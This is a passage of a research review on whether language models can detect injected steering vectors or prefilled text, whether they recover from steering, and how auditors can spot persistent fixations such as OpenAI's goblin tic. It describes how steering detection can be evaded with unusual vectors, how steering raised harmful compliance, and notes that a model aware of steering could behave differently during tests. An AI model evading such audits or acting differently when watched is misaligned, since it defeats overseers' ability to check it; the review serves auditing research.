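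Singh and colleagues raise a related doubt about asking a model whether it relies on memory or on the prompt. Earlier researchers had given models conflicts, such as "Paris" in memory and "Rome" in the prompt, and measured from the activations how strongly each answer was represented. They found that models could learn from examples to predict these measurements. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on only the names involved, and it did as well or better. On one of the measurements, which had three possible labels, the classifier reached 50% accuracy against 46% for Llama-3-70B. The models may therefore have been predicting the measurements from the names, perhaps from how common they are, rather than from their own activations.

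### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer the fullest reply to these objections in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Their group includes Lindsey, and they worked mostly on Gemma-3-27B. They first varied the prompt. The model had a moderate detection rate and no false positives with the original wording, with a version that invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and with one that understated how often injections happened. This suggests that the model doesn't report an injection merely as an excuse to mention the concept. However, when the researchers described injections as "strong associations", or asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, false positives rose and detection fell.

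They then looked for the mechanism, using a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks like the one behind attribution graphs. They found two groups of features:

- **Gate features**, in later layers, push the model towards "No". They are most active when there is no injection.
- **Evidence carriers**, mostly in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each responds to certain kinds of disturbance. Some are tied to a topic, such as geology when the concept is granite. They suppress the gates.

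The model answers "No" by default, and an injection that activates enough evidence carriers suppresses this default. To test this, Macar and colleagues kept the injection but reset the 200 strongest gate features to their values without it. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from a steered run into an unsteered one, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25% of the time.

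Several results count against the idea that injected vectors simply push the model towards answering "yes". Removing the contribution of the 200 features that most favor "Yes" hardly changed detection. If some vectors worked only because they pointed in a "yes" direction, their opposites should push the model towards "no". But when the researchers injected the difference between the vectors for two easily detected concepts, and separately its exact opposite, the model reported an injection both times in 23.3% of pairs. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also asked Gemma-3-27B 100 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and no injection changed an answer to "yes".

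But the circuit doesn't fully resolve the objection. Many of the gate features also respond to negative answers in ordinary text, so they may belong to a general mechanism for answering "no" that a disturbance can weaken. A large set of features that each respond to some disturbance is also roughly what Singh and colleagues mean by detecting that something is unusual. Macar and colleagues agree with Lederman and Mahowald that naming the concept depends on mostly separate mechanisms in later layers.

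Studies also disagree somewhat about which components produce these reports. In Gemma-3-27B, Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head was important and that removing whole attention layers had little effect. In the smaller models that had to locate an altered token, Zou and colleagues found 32 attention heads that influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two more that help select the position. The tasks and models differ, so both findings may be right. If they are, there is no single circuit that an auditor could check in every model.

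### What preference training adds

Learning to predict text is not enough for a model to detect injections. Before Gemma-3-27B had any training as an assistant, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. Macar and colleagues traced when the ability appears in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses, the model reported injections more often on unaltered runs than on altered ones. The ability appeared at the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favor the preferred response in a pair over the rejected one. False positives fell to about zero, while the model still reported a moderate share of real injections.

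The effect seems to depend on the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses. Shuffling the preference labels removed it, and training only on the preferred responses did not produce it. The subject of the training data made little difference. None of this training involved injections, so the ability must be a side effect of learning something else. Preference training may teach the model a firm default of answering "no", which strong disturbances then override. That would explain why the main improvement was fewer false positives.

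Training can also hide a model's ability to detect an injected thought. A model that has learned to deny having thoughts may also deny having an injected one, so Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma-3-27B's activations that leads it to refuse requests. At a fairly low injection strength, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the false positive rate on unaltered runs rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a model specifically to detect steering can raise detection further, as the next section describes.

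### A signal that does not reach the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a model can answer "no" while its activations indicate "yes". They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a stricter design than Lindsey's. They steered the model by adding a vector to its activations, but only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. Because the text was fixed and the vector was gone, any information about the injection had to come from the results that a transformer stores for earlier tokens and uses when it processes later ones.

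When the researchers asked a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document that explained how a transformer can draw on its earlier computations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false-positive rate rose only to 0.8%. Anyone sampling answers to the plain question would have concluded that the model couldn't detect injections.

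The logit lens, which reads next-token probabilities from earlier layers, showed that after an injection "yes" became dominant around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, and that the last two or three layers mostly suppressed it. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in their two larger models. Even when the models denied an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times what it was without one. Injections had the opposite effect on unrelated questions, which is further evidence against a general push towards "yes". An investigator with access to activations could therefore read this signal and ignore the model's stated answer.

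Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could also recover some information about which concept they had injected. They gave the model a list of nine concepts and measured how much information its choice, read from a late layer, carried about the injected one. Perfect identification would give $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. The model's choice carried 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. Their best prompt reached 1.66 bits, and with that prompt the model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

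The other prompts don't support the idea that accurate information helps models introspect. A false explanation, that someone had fine-tuned the weights, worked about as well as the true one. The highest accuracy, 84%, came from combining a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient with meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Injections also shifted the answers to some confusing factual questions by up to 26 percentage points. Accuracy depends heavily on the wording, and nobody can yet predict which wording will work, so an auditor would have to calibrate the question on each model with known injections and unaltered runs.

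### Injected concepts that pass for evidence

All these experiments use text. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested whether six open models could distinguish an injected concept from something they could see in an image. Each trial paired an image with a prompt that asked what the main visible object was, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was.

In 35% of trials with a plain gray image, Gemma-3-27B reported the injection and named the concept without claiming to see it. It falsely reported an injection in only three of 972 trials without one. None of the other five models showed a clear ability to name injected concepts. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, reported 61% of the injections but named the concept in only about 3% of trials, less often than when asked for the first word that came to mind.

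Asking repeatedly helps less than the average success rate suggests. When the researchers sampled five answers for each concept, Gemma succeeded in 32% of them. If every concept had been equally easy, at least one of the five answers would have been right for about 128 of the 150 concepts, but the actual number was 70. Gemma apparently identifies some concepts reliably and others hardly ever, so five denials about the same injection are not independent pieces of evidence.

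A real object in the image lowered detection from 45% to 15% and full successes from 35% to under 3%. The model usually still named the visible object correctly, so the decline was mainly in its reports about the injection. This is discouraging for practical use, because people who worry about tampering have normally given the model a document or an image.

Stronger injections didn't help either, because they made Gemma more likely to report the concept as something it could see. With the gray image, this happened in no trials at half the usual strength, 23% at the usual strength and 51% at twice that strength. Injections at the positions where the model processes the image misled it even more, and one made it describe pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. When the researchers asked for ordinary captions, injected objects appeared in up to 87% of captions for photographs that were not labelled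 as containing them. The injections had much less effect on answers to yes-or-no questions about the objects, so a user who doubts a caption may learn something by asking whether the object is there.

A model can also mistake a concept that came from the evidence for an injected one. With a slightly different prompt and no injection, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of objects. The thoughts it reported were associations with what it saw, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

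Gemma 3 and the two models that did best in Lindsey's tests, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, all date from 2025. There seem to be no published injection results for the Claude, GPT or Gemini models released since mid-2026, so the 20% figure may be well out of date for the best current models.

### Recognizing prefilled text

A tester can also ask a model whether it wrote the text in its own turn. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They chose harmless questions that a model answered consistently, such as a choice between indie games and blockbusters. They then inserted text (a prefill) in the model's turn that argued for the other option, and asked the model whether it had written everything itself. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9–35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and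 never flagged its own text. With the best prompt tested, it flagged 95% of insertions in its reasoning, but warning models about prefills in advance also caused more false alarms.

The models seem to rely heavily on style. Claude models became much better at recognizing inserted reasoning when a different model had reworded it, and imitating a model's own style made the insertion harder to detect. In one set of transcripts, Opus 4.5 was detecting hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident. On transcripts of programming tasks, the newer Opus 4.6 denied producing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. When the researchers only asked models to continue an altered conversation, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were the only ones that ever mentioned the inserted text unprompted, and they rarely did.

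## Training a model to notice steering, and whether it can recover

Without special training, the best models named an injected concept in about a fifth of trials, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the question. Researchers can improve on this by training, because they can inject vectors themselves to produce as many labelled examples as they like. But a user also needs a steered model to answer correctly, and training models to report steering has not made their answers correct.

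### Training on known injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They made a steering vector for each of 500 concepts in much the same way as Lindsey. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model, at strengths from 0.5 to 16. The training examples about steering were a mix:

- **Injected (50%).** The model had to report the injection and name the concept.
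- **Mismatched (25%).** The prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one.
- **Noise (12.5%).** The vector was random but as long as a concept vector, and the right answer was that there was no injection.
- **Clean (12.5%).** There was no vector.

The researchers also included an equal number of ordinary instructions in the training, intending to preserve the models' other abilities. They left the original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to the originals. This took about four hours per model on one graphics processor. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts, including "violin", "infinity", chess notation and words in 13 languages.

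| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model reported an injection on clean inputs in this test. In a separate test that varied which token received the vector, Gemma 2 9B had a false-positive rate of 4–6%, so the absence of false positives in the first test may depend on the set-up. Nobody has explained why two of the models learned so much less than the others.

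Gemma 2 9B reported 56% of the injections at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2, but none at strength 0.5, even though its training had included steering that light. Its detection rate rose more sharply than a matched filter's would. A filter with the same detection rates at strengths 1 and 2 would also catch about 29% of injections at 0.5 and falsely flag about 10% of clean inputs.

Much smaller changes to a model can also improve detection. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that they added to one layer of Gemma-3-27B at all times. On 100 new concepts, it raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points and caused no false positives. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trained Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. Averaged over layers and strengths, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%, while the 8-billion-parameter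 model's rose only from 16.8% to 28.3%. The smaller model improved less when its training was less varied, reaching only 28.2% when all the training injections were at the same layer. Training on random noise instead of concepts got it to 14.9%.

Singh and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general ability to introspect. Macar and colleagues think their vector mostly amplifies a mechanism the model already had, partly because it also helped with injections at layers after the one where they added it. An investigator could use the reports in either case, but a mechanism built for one task may fail on vectors unlike those in its training, as the adapters did.

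### Which vectors a trained model notices

Fonseca Rivera and Africa made concept vectors in several other ways, scaled them to the same length, and tested whether Gemma 2 9B detected them.

| How they made the vector | Cosine similarity to the training method's vector | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference between other kinds of center, such as medians | 0.91–0.94 | 96% |
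| Weights of a linear classifier or regression | 0.70–0.86 | 64–91% |
| Directions based on how the activations vary | 0.24–0.29 | 1–9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Detection correlates strongly (above 0.9) with how close a vector's direction is to those used in training. The model had learned to recognize a family of directions, which includes the vectors for new concepts if the researcher makes them in the usual way. It had not learned to recognize that something was wrong with its activations, partly because training taught it to answer "no" when the vector was noise.

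In a separate control, the model reported 6% of random vectors. The study counts these reports as errors because the vectors represent no concept. But every vector altered the activations, so an investigator looking for tampering would count the other 94% as misses. An attacker who knew how the model had been trained could choose a vector unlike those used in training to try to evade detection. Such a vector would be of little use unless it also changed the answer, which the detection rates don't measure.

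Text in the prompt can also hide an injection. When the prompt contained a false claim that the injected thought was about another concept, Gemma 2 9B still named the right one 89% of the time. When the context was about another concept, such as cats while the vector was for dogs, the success rate fell to 70% at one of the lower injection strengths, and the model usually erred by reporting nothing unusual. Real prompts are nearly always about something, so the second result is probably closer to how the method would perform in practice.

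### How different vectors produce the same report

A vector for "anger" and one for "chess notation" point in different directions, yet both lead the trained model to say that it has detected something. To see how, the researchers ran Gemma 2 9B with and without each vector and calculated the difference in its activations at every later layer:

$$\Delta_c^{(\ell)} = h_{\text{steered}}^{(\ell)} - h_{\text{clean}}^{(\ell)}$$

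Here $c$ is the concept and $\ell$ the layer. Averaging the differences at the last layer over the training concepts gives a shared "detection direction". For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity between $\Delta_c^{(\ell)}$ and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28, where the vector was added, to about 0.75 at layer 41. So the later layers gradually rotate different vectors towards the same direction. By the last layer, the difference for "anger" strongly favored the words "Yes" and "detect" and strongly disfavored "No".

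The rotated vector is enough to trigger the report. The researchers fitted a formula, $\hat\Delta = Av + b$, that predicts the last-layer difference from the injected vector $v$. Adding only this prediction, at the last layer, raised the probability of a detection report to 0.503, compared with 0.502 after an ordinary injection and about 0.35 without one. Adding the original concept vector there gave 0.326. No small group of attention heads was responsible for the rotation. Removing the five most important heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%.

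### What the training costs

The adapter badly damaged Gemma 2 9B's other abilities. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The researchers recovered part of the loss by multiplying the adapter's weights by a factor below 1.

| Adapter strength | Detection | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95% | 13.0% | 51.1% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
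| 0.7 | 77% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| 0 (original model) | 0% | 82.8% | 73.9% |

None of these settings is attractive. At 0.9 the model detects every injection but still fails two-thirds of the arithmetic problems, while at 0.5 it misses most injections. The Qwen models lost less. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports that its best training recipe lowered MMLU scores by only about 2 points for each of two Llama models, so training a model to notice injections doesn't have to damage it severely.

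### Noticing without resisting

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that all five models they tested were more easily steered into wrong answers after being trained to detect steering. For each of 150 factual questions, they chose a plausible wrong answer, made a steering vector for it and counted how often the steered model gave that answer. The increase after training ranged from 4.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B (24.2% to 28.6%) to 25.4 for Gemma 2 9B (14.1% to 39.6%).

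They also steered Qwen2.5-32B towards complying with harmful requests. At the highest steering strength, the original model complied with 19% of 100 requests and the trained model with 55%. Without steering, the rates were 1% and 23%, so 22 points of the 36-point gap were already there. Whether the trained model was also easier to steer depends on how the effect is measured. Steering raised the compliance rate by 32 points in the trained model and 18 in the original, but it multiplied the odds of compliance by about 4 in the trained model and 23 in the original.

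The researchers give two reasons for the gap between detection and resistance. The first is that the model reports the steering by one route and produces its answer by another, so the report does not cancel the steering vector. The second is that the adapter overwrites parts of the model that support factual recall and refusals.

The first reason fits the rotation result. To undo the steering, the model would have to subtract $\alpha v$ from its activations, whereas the detection direction only makes it say "yes". Subtraction could work even several layers after the injection. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. This removed the vector's specific effect on the task in all 14 cases, unless the subtraction came late in the network. In Gemma 2 9B, signs of detection appear within about six layers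 of the injection, so the model may have time to act on them, but the training didn't reward it for doing so. The model also only had to give an answer in the factual test, so nobody knows whether it had detected the steering.

The second reason is also plausible, because Gemma 2 9B suffered both the worst damage to its general abilities and the largest rise in steered answers. The study instead links that rise to Gemma's strong detection, but Qwen2.5-32B detected more injections and its rise was only about half as large. Training an equally large adapter on something other than detection would settle this, but the study doesn't include that comparison. Testing the scaled-down adapters on the factual questions would also help, because if damage was the cause, a setting that restored arithmetic should also restore resistance to steering.

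Part of the increase may come from how the test counts success. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5-32B's responses were incoherent, so it could give the planted answer at most 45% of the time. The trained model stayed fluent, so it had more chances to give the planted answer. The researchers also made separate vectors for the original and trained versions, and one set may have worked better. The results show that detection training did not protect these models, but not that the ability to detect steering makes a model easier to steer.

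A model can stay coherent under steering without detecting it. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that a model's layers tend to pull disturbed activations back towards "basins", regions typical of normal text. A small push may therefore have little effect, while a larger one can move the activations into a neighboring basin. In Llama 3 8B, steering at a single token into the basin for refusals was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. The correction that keeps the text fluent may then also keep the model on the wrong answer. This is only a possible explanation for the fluent wrong answers, because they did not study models trained to detect steering.

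A developer could also give the model a way to act on what it notices. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) told OLMo-2-32B that they had applied an "adjustment" to its internals, but not what the adjustment did. They also gave it tools to control the steering. The model regularly removed vectors associated with distress and similar states. It did so more often when the vectors were stronger, and significantly more often than it removed random vectors. But the model had seen what it wrote under the adjustment, so it may have relied on that text instead of its internal state.

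### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Some models recover from steering without being trained to. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models practical questions, such as how to organize a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated feature at every token of the reply. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A second model looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

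In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while it was steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and about half of those restarts improved the answer, a recovery rate of 3.8%. The other four models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, recovered less than 1% of the time. They were all smaller, but the study included only one large model, so size may not be the reason. Llama-3.3-70B recovered at almost the same rate, 3.6%, when it was steered with vectors made from Wikipedia articles instead of features.

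The measure misses silent recoveries, in which a model returns to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried to count these with another automatic judge, but abandoned it because it flagged more recoveries than a human reader found. Some answers also never left the topic, so the recovery rate among derailed answers must be somewhat higher than 3.8%, though it would still be low.

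None of the models restarted in the 7,892 trials without steering. But a restart may not be a reliable sign of steering, since a model could restart just because it has read its own off-topic text.

### Reading the text or resisting the push

To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of derailed answers and prefilled them in the turn of an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B. The unsteered model restarted 7.0–13.5% of the time, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. When they steered the model on the same questions, it restarted 2–3% of the time, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. (The steered restart rate is lower than 7.4% because they chose questions that had produced long off-topic answers.) So the text alone can prompt a restart, and continued steering makes both restarting and recovering harder. A restart is evidence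 of odd text in the model's turn, which could come from steering or a prefill.

What happens after the restart is less clear. The steering vector is still active, so the model has to stay on topic despite it. Sensible text already in the context might be enough to keep the model on topic. The researchers tested this on 447 successful recoveries by comparing how relevant the steered text was under three conditions.

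| Text before the part they scored | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage written without steering, as long as the real correction | 30.4 |
| The model's own derailed answer and restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the particular wording of the correction, internal mechanisms that the correction activates, or both. But the recoveries in the last row were selected because their second attempts improved, unlike the continuations in the middle row, so some of the remaining gap is probably due to selection. Restarting the model several times from just after each correction, with the steering on, would show how much.

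The researchers also found 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched the question and answers that didn't. Switching these features off reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off similar random features did not reduce it. This suggests that the features contribute to recovery. Only about half of them were more active in off-topic text, so they are not simply detectors of drift. On 20 new questions, the rate fell from 5.0% (12 recoveries) to 3.8% (9 recoveries), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

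### Encouraging recovery

Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting off topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% of steered answers, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts failed with or without the instruction, so it made the model try more often without making it better at recovering. The instruction is easy to add and requires no access to activations. Before using restarts as an alarm, though, a developer would have to check how often the instruction causes them in unsteered answers, because the count of zero restarts in those answers comes from prompts without it.

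Training on examples had a similar result. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of answers that go off topic, admit it and start again, training only on the correction. With more of these examples, the steered model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. None of the training took place under steering, so the model practiced writing corrections only when no steering vector was applied.

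Both research groups propose the missing experiment, which is to steer a model during training and reward it for answering correctly anyway. If that worked, it could also make steering less useful for safety. Researchers use steering in safety tests, for example to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, and some developers may want to use it to prevent harmful behavior. A model trained to cancel added vectors might also cancel the ones used for these purposes. A model that only notices the vectors could still behave differently during a test, which would make the result a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

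## Finding a persistent fixation in large numbers of outputs

One reply was enough to show that something was wrong with Golden Gate Claude, and with a steered model that answered a question about probability by describing standing and sitting. Most fixations are milder. Comparing a software bug to a goblin is an ordinary metaphor, and a reader has no reason to suspect a habit until goblins appear in many replies to people who never mentioned them.

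Suppose the old version of a model mentions goblins in 0.1% of its replies and the new version in 0.275%. The new version is then 2.75 times as likely to mention goblins in a given reply, so one mention is weak evidence that the reply came from the new version, and a reply without one is almost no evidence either way. Someone who reads 100 replies from the new version has a 24% chance of seeing at least one mention, compared with 10% for the old version. The difference becomes clear only over thousands of replies, but anyone who has that many can count the mentions without access to the model's activations.

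### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

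A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and a second analysis looked at where the mentions came from. Many were in replies to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. This option added a system prompt that told the model, among other things, to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy replies were 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of replies gives the ratio between their rates:

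$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

Nerdy replies had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins per reply as the others. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the model had only picked up a trend from the internet. Some of the gap may exist because people who choose a nerdy personality also ask more questions about fantasy games.

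The system prompt included an instruction to be playful but none to mention goblins, so OpenAI suspected that training had caused the fixation. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward with no such preference would do so in about half. This doesn't quite prove that the reward favored the words themselves, because playful replies might score well for other reasons and also contain more goblins. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the same replies would show how much the word itself affected the score.

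The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, which suggests that the habit had transferred to responses without it. Developers also reuse a model's outputs as training examples, so a tic rewarded at one stage can enter the data for the next. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics.

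OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction in Codex telling the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports. An instruction like this can hide a fixation that remains in the weights, so a tester should also count mentions of the theme with the instruction removed. Codex users can remove it with a command that OpenAI published.

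### How many replies a comparison needs

To compare two versions, a tester needs enough replies that chance is unlikely to hide a real difference. If a theme appears in a share $p_1$ of the old version's replies and $p_2$ of the new version's, the usual approximation for the number of replies from each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI published the relative increases but not the underlying rates, so the table uses an assumed starting rate of 0.1% unless it lists a different one.

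| Change in the share of replies | Replies needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.275% (a rise of 175%, as for "goblin") | about 9,600 |
| 0.1% to 0.152% (a rise of 52%, as for "gremlin") | about 73,000 |
| 1% to 2.75% (a rise of 175% in a more common word) | about 940 |
| 0.1% to 0.275%, when testing 10,000 words at once | about 36,000 |
| 1.1% to 1.275% (the first row plus 1% legitimate uses) | about 60,000 |

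If the tester collected 9,600 replies from each version, they would expect about 10 replies from the old version and 26 from the new version to mention a goblin.

The row for 10,000 words applies when nobody has a particular word in mind. Testing each word at the 5% level would produce about 500 false alarms even if nothing had changed, so the tester needs much stronger evidence for each word. The safety researcher had a hunch about goblins and gremlins, which removed most of the need for stronger evidence.

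These numbers also help explain why a fixation can spread unnoticed. Suppose the share of Nerdy replies mentioning goblins rose from 2% to 6%, and the share elsewhere also tripled, from a rate 78 times lower. Detecting the rise under the Nerdy prompt would take about 370 replies each from before and after, but detecting it elsewhere would take about 31,000 each.

The formula assumes that the replies are independent. Ten replies to the same prompt, or ten from one long conversation about dragons, count for less than ten replies to unrelated prompts.

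### From a count to a cause

An investigator can follow much the same route as OpenAI, with a few more controls:

1. **Compare rates** across versions of the model and across settings, such as personalities and system prompts. Using the same prompts for each removes differences between users.
2. **Remove uses that the prompt called for.** OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. As the last row of the table shows, legitimate uses in just 1% of replies would raise the sample needed from 9,600 to 60,000. Whoever judges the uses should not know which version wrote the reply.
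3. **Rerun unrelated prompts** without any system prompt or stored information about the user. If the theme disappears, as it should have in the Grok case, hidden input was probably the cause. If it persists, the weights or altered activations are more likely.
4. **Trace the theme to its source** by checking whether any reward favors outputs that contain it, and by searching the training data.

Outsiders can usually do everything except the tracing, which requires the developer's records.

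### What word counts miss

A biased recommendation may contain no unusual words. Suppose a model chooses between three equally good suppliers and names one of them 45% of the time instead of a third of the time. About 130 requests would be enough to detect this, far fewer than for the goblins, because every reply names a supplier. But someone has to think of asking about suppliers. Real suppliers also differ, so the tester should rotate the names among the descriptions. If the model keeps preferring the same name whichever description it is paired with, the preference is not based on the evidence.

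A theme can also appear in many different words. Counting "goblin" misses mentions of raccoons and pigeons, and no short list of words captures a tendency to turn conversations towards the nature of consciousness. To detect that tendency, someone has to read the replies or have a language model sort them by topic.

Anthropic has looked for persistent fixations in conversations between two copies of the same model. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researcher Kyle Fish recalls setting up many open-ended conversations between copies of Claude, along with tools to categorize the results. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic named one recurring pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared several models, using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. Its opening instruction was only that the models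 could act freely.

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The spiritual bliss pattern, with its long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 0.2 for Opus 4.5. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centered on uncertainty, usually about its own experience.

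With differences this large, ten conversations from each model would usually be enough to tell Sonnet 4 from Opus 4.6. But the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. A conversation with another AI gives a model some reason to bring up consciousness, and each copy reads what the other has written, so a slight tendency can grow over 30 turns.

The same system card reports that Mythos Preview brought up the cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. When users asked about him, it gave replies such as "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened, so, like the first few mentions of goblins, it is a lead to investigate.

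### Searching for themes nobody has named

Since 2025, several groups have automated the search for unknown themes. One approach counts concepts instead of words. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, fed each text to Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 65,000 sparse autoencoder features became active anywhere in it. They then looked for features active in more of one model's replies than another's. Because Llama only processes the finished text, the method works on output from any model, including closed ones.

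The same features can reveal themes that occur together. In one test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten generated texts among 990 ordinary ones. One planted pattern was that economic opinions were always conservative. The features revealed this pattern, but a language model that read the whole collection found it in only some of the orders in which the texts were shuffled.

They also found a real verbal tic by starting from training data. In 10,000 examples used to train Tulu-3, an open model, features for mathematics and lists in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the response. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that had generated the examples. Tulu-3 had learned to write this sentence, particularly for problems with several parts and a named character. As with the goblins, the habit had spread to another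 kind of prompt, and Tulu-3 sometimes wrote the sentence on coding questions too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained from the same base model, never wrote it.

A language model can also propose the differences itself. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare pairs of replies to 1,000 real user prompts, then grouped similar differences, summarized each group and checked the summaries on 500 new prompts. This worked about as well as the method based on features, although Jiang and colleagues had found features better and two to eight times cheaper. Both methods detected a change between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented, but one described it as more use of tables and the other as more "pipe" and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with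 tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Kempf and colleagues score each description on several measures, including frequency and accuracy. Frequency is how often the behavior distinguishes a pair of replies, and accuracy is how often the description identifies the right model in those pairs. For a model that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice, the description "harmful advice" had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 pairs. A single combined score could have ranked it below trivial differences in style.

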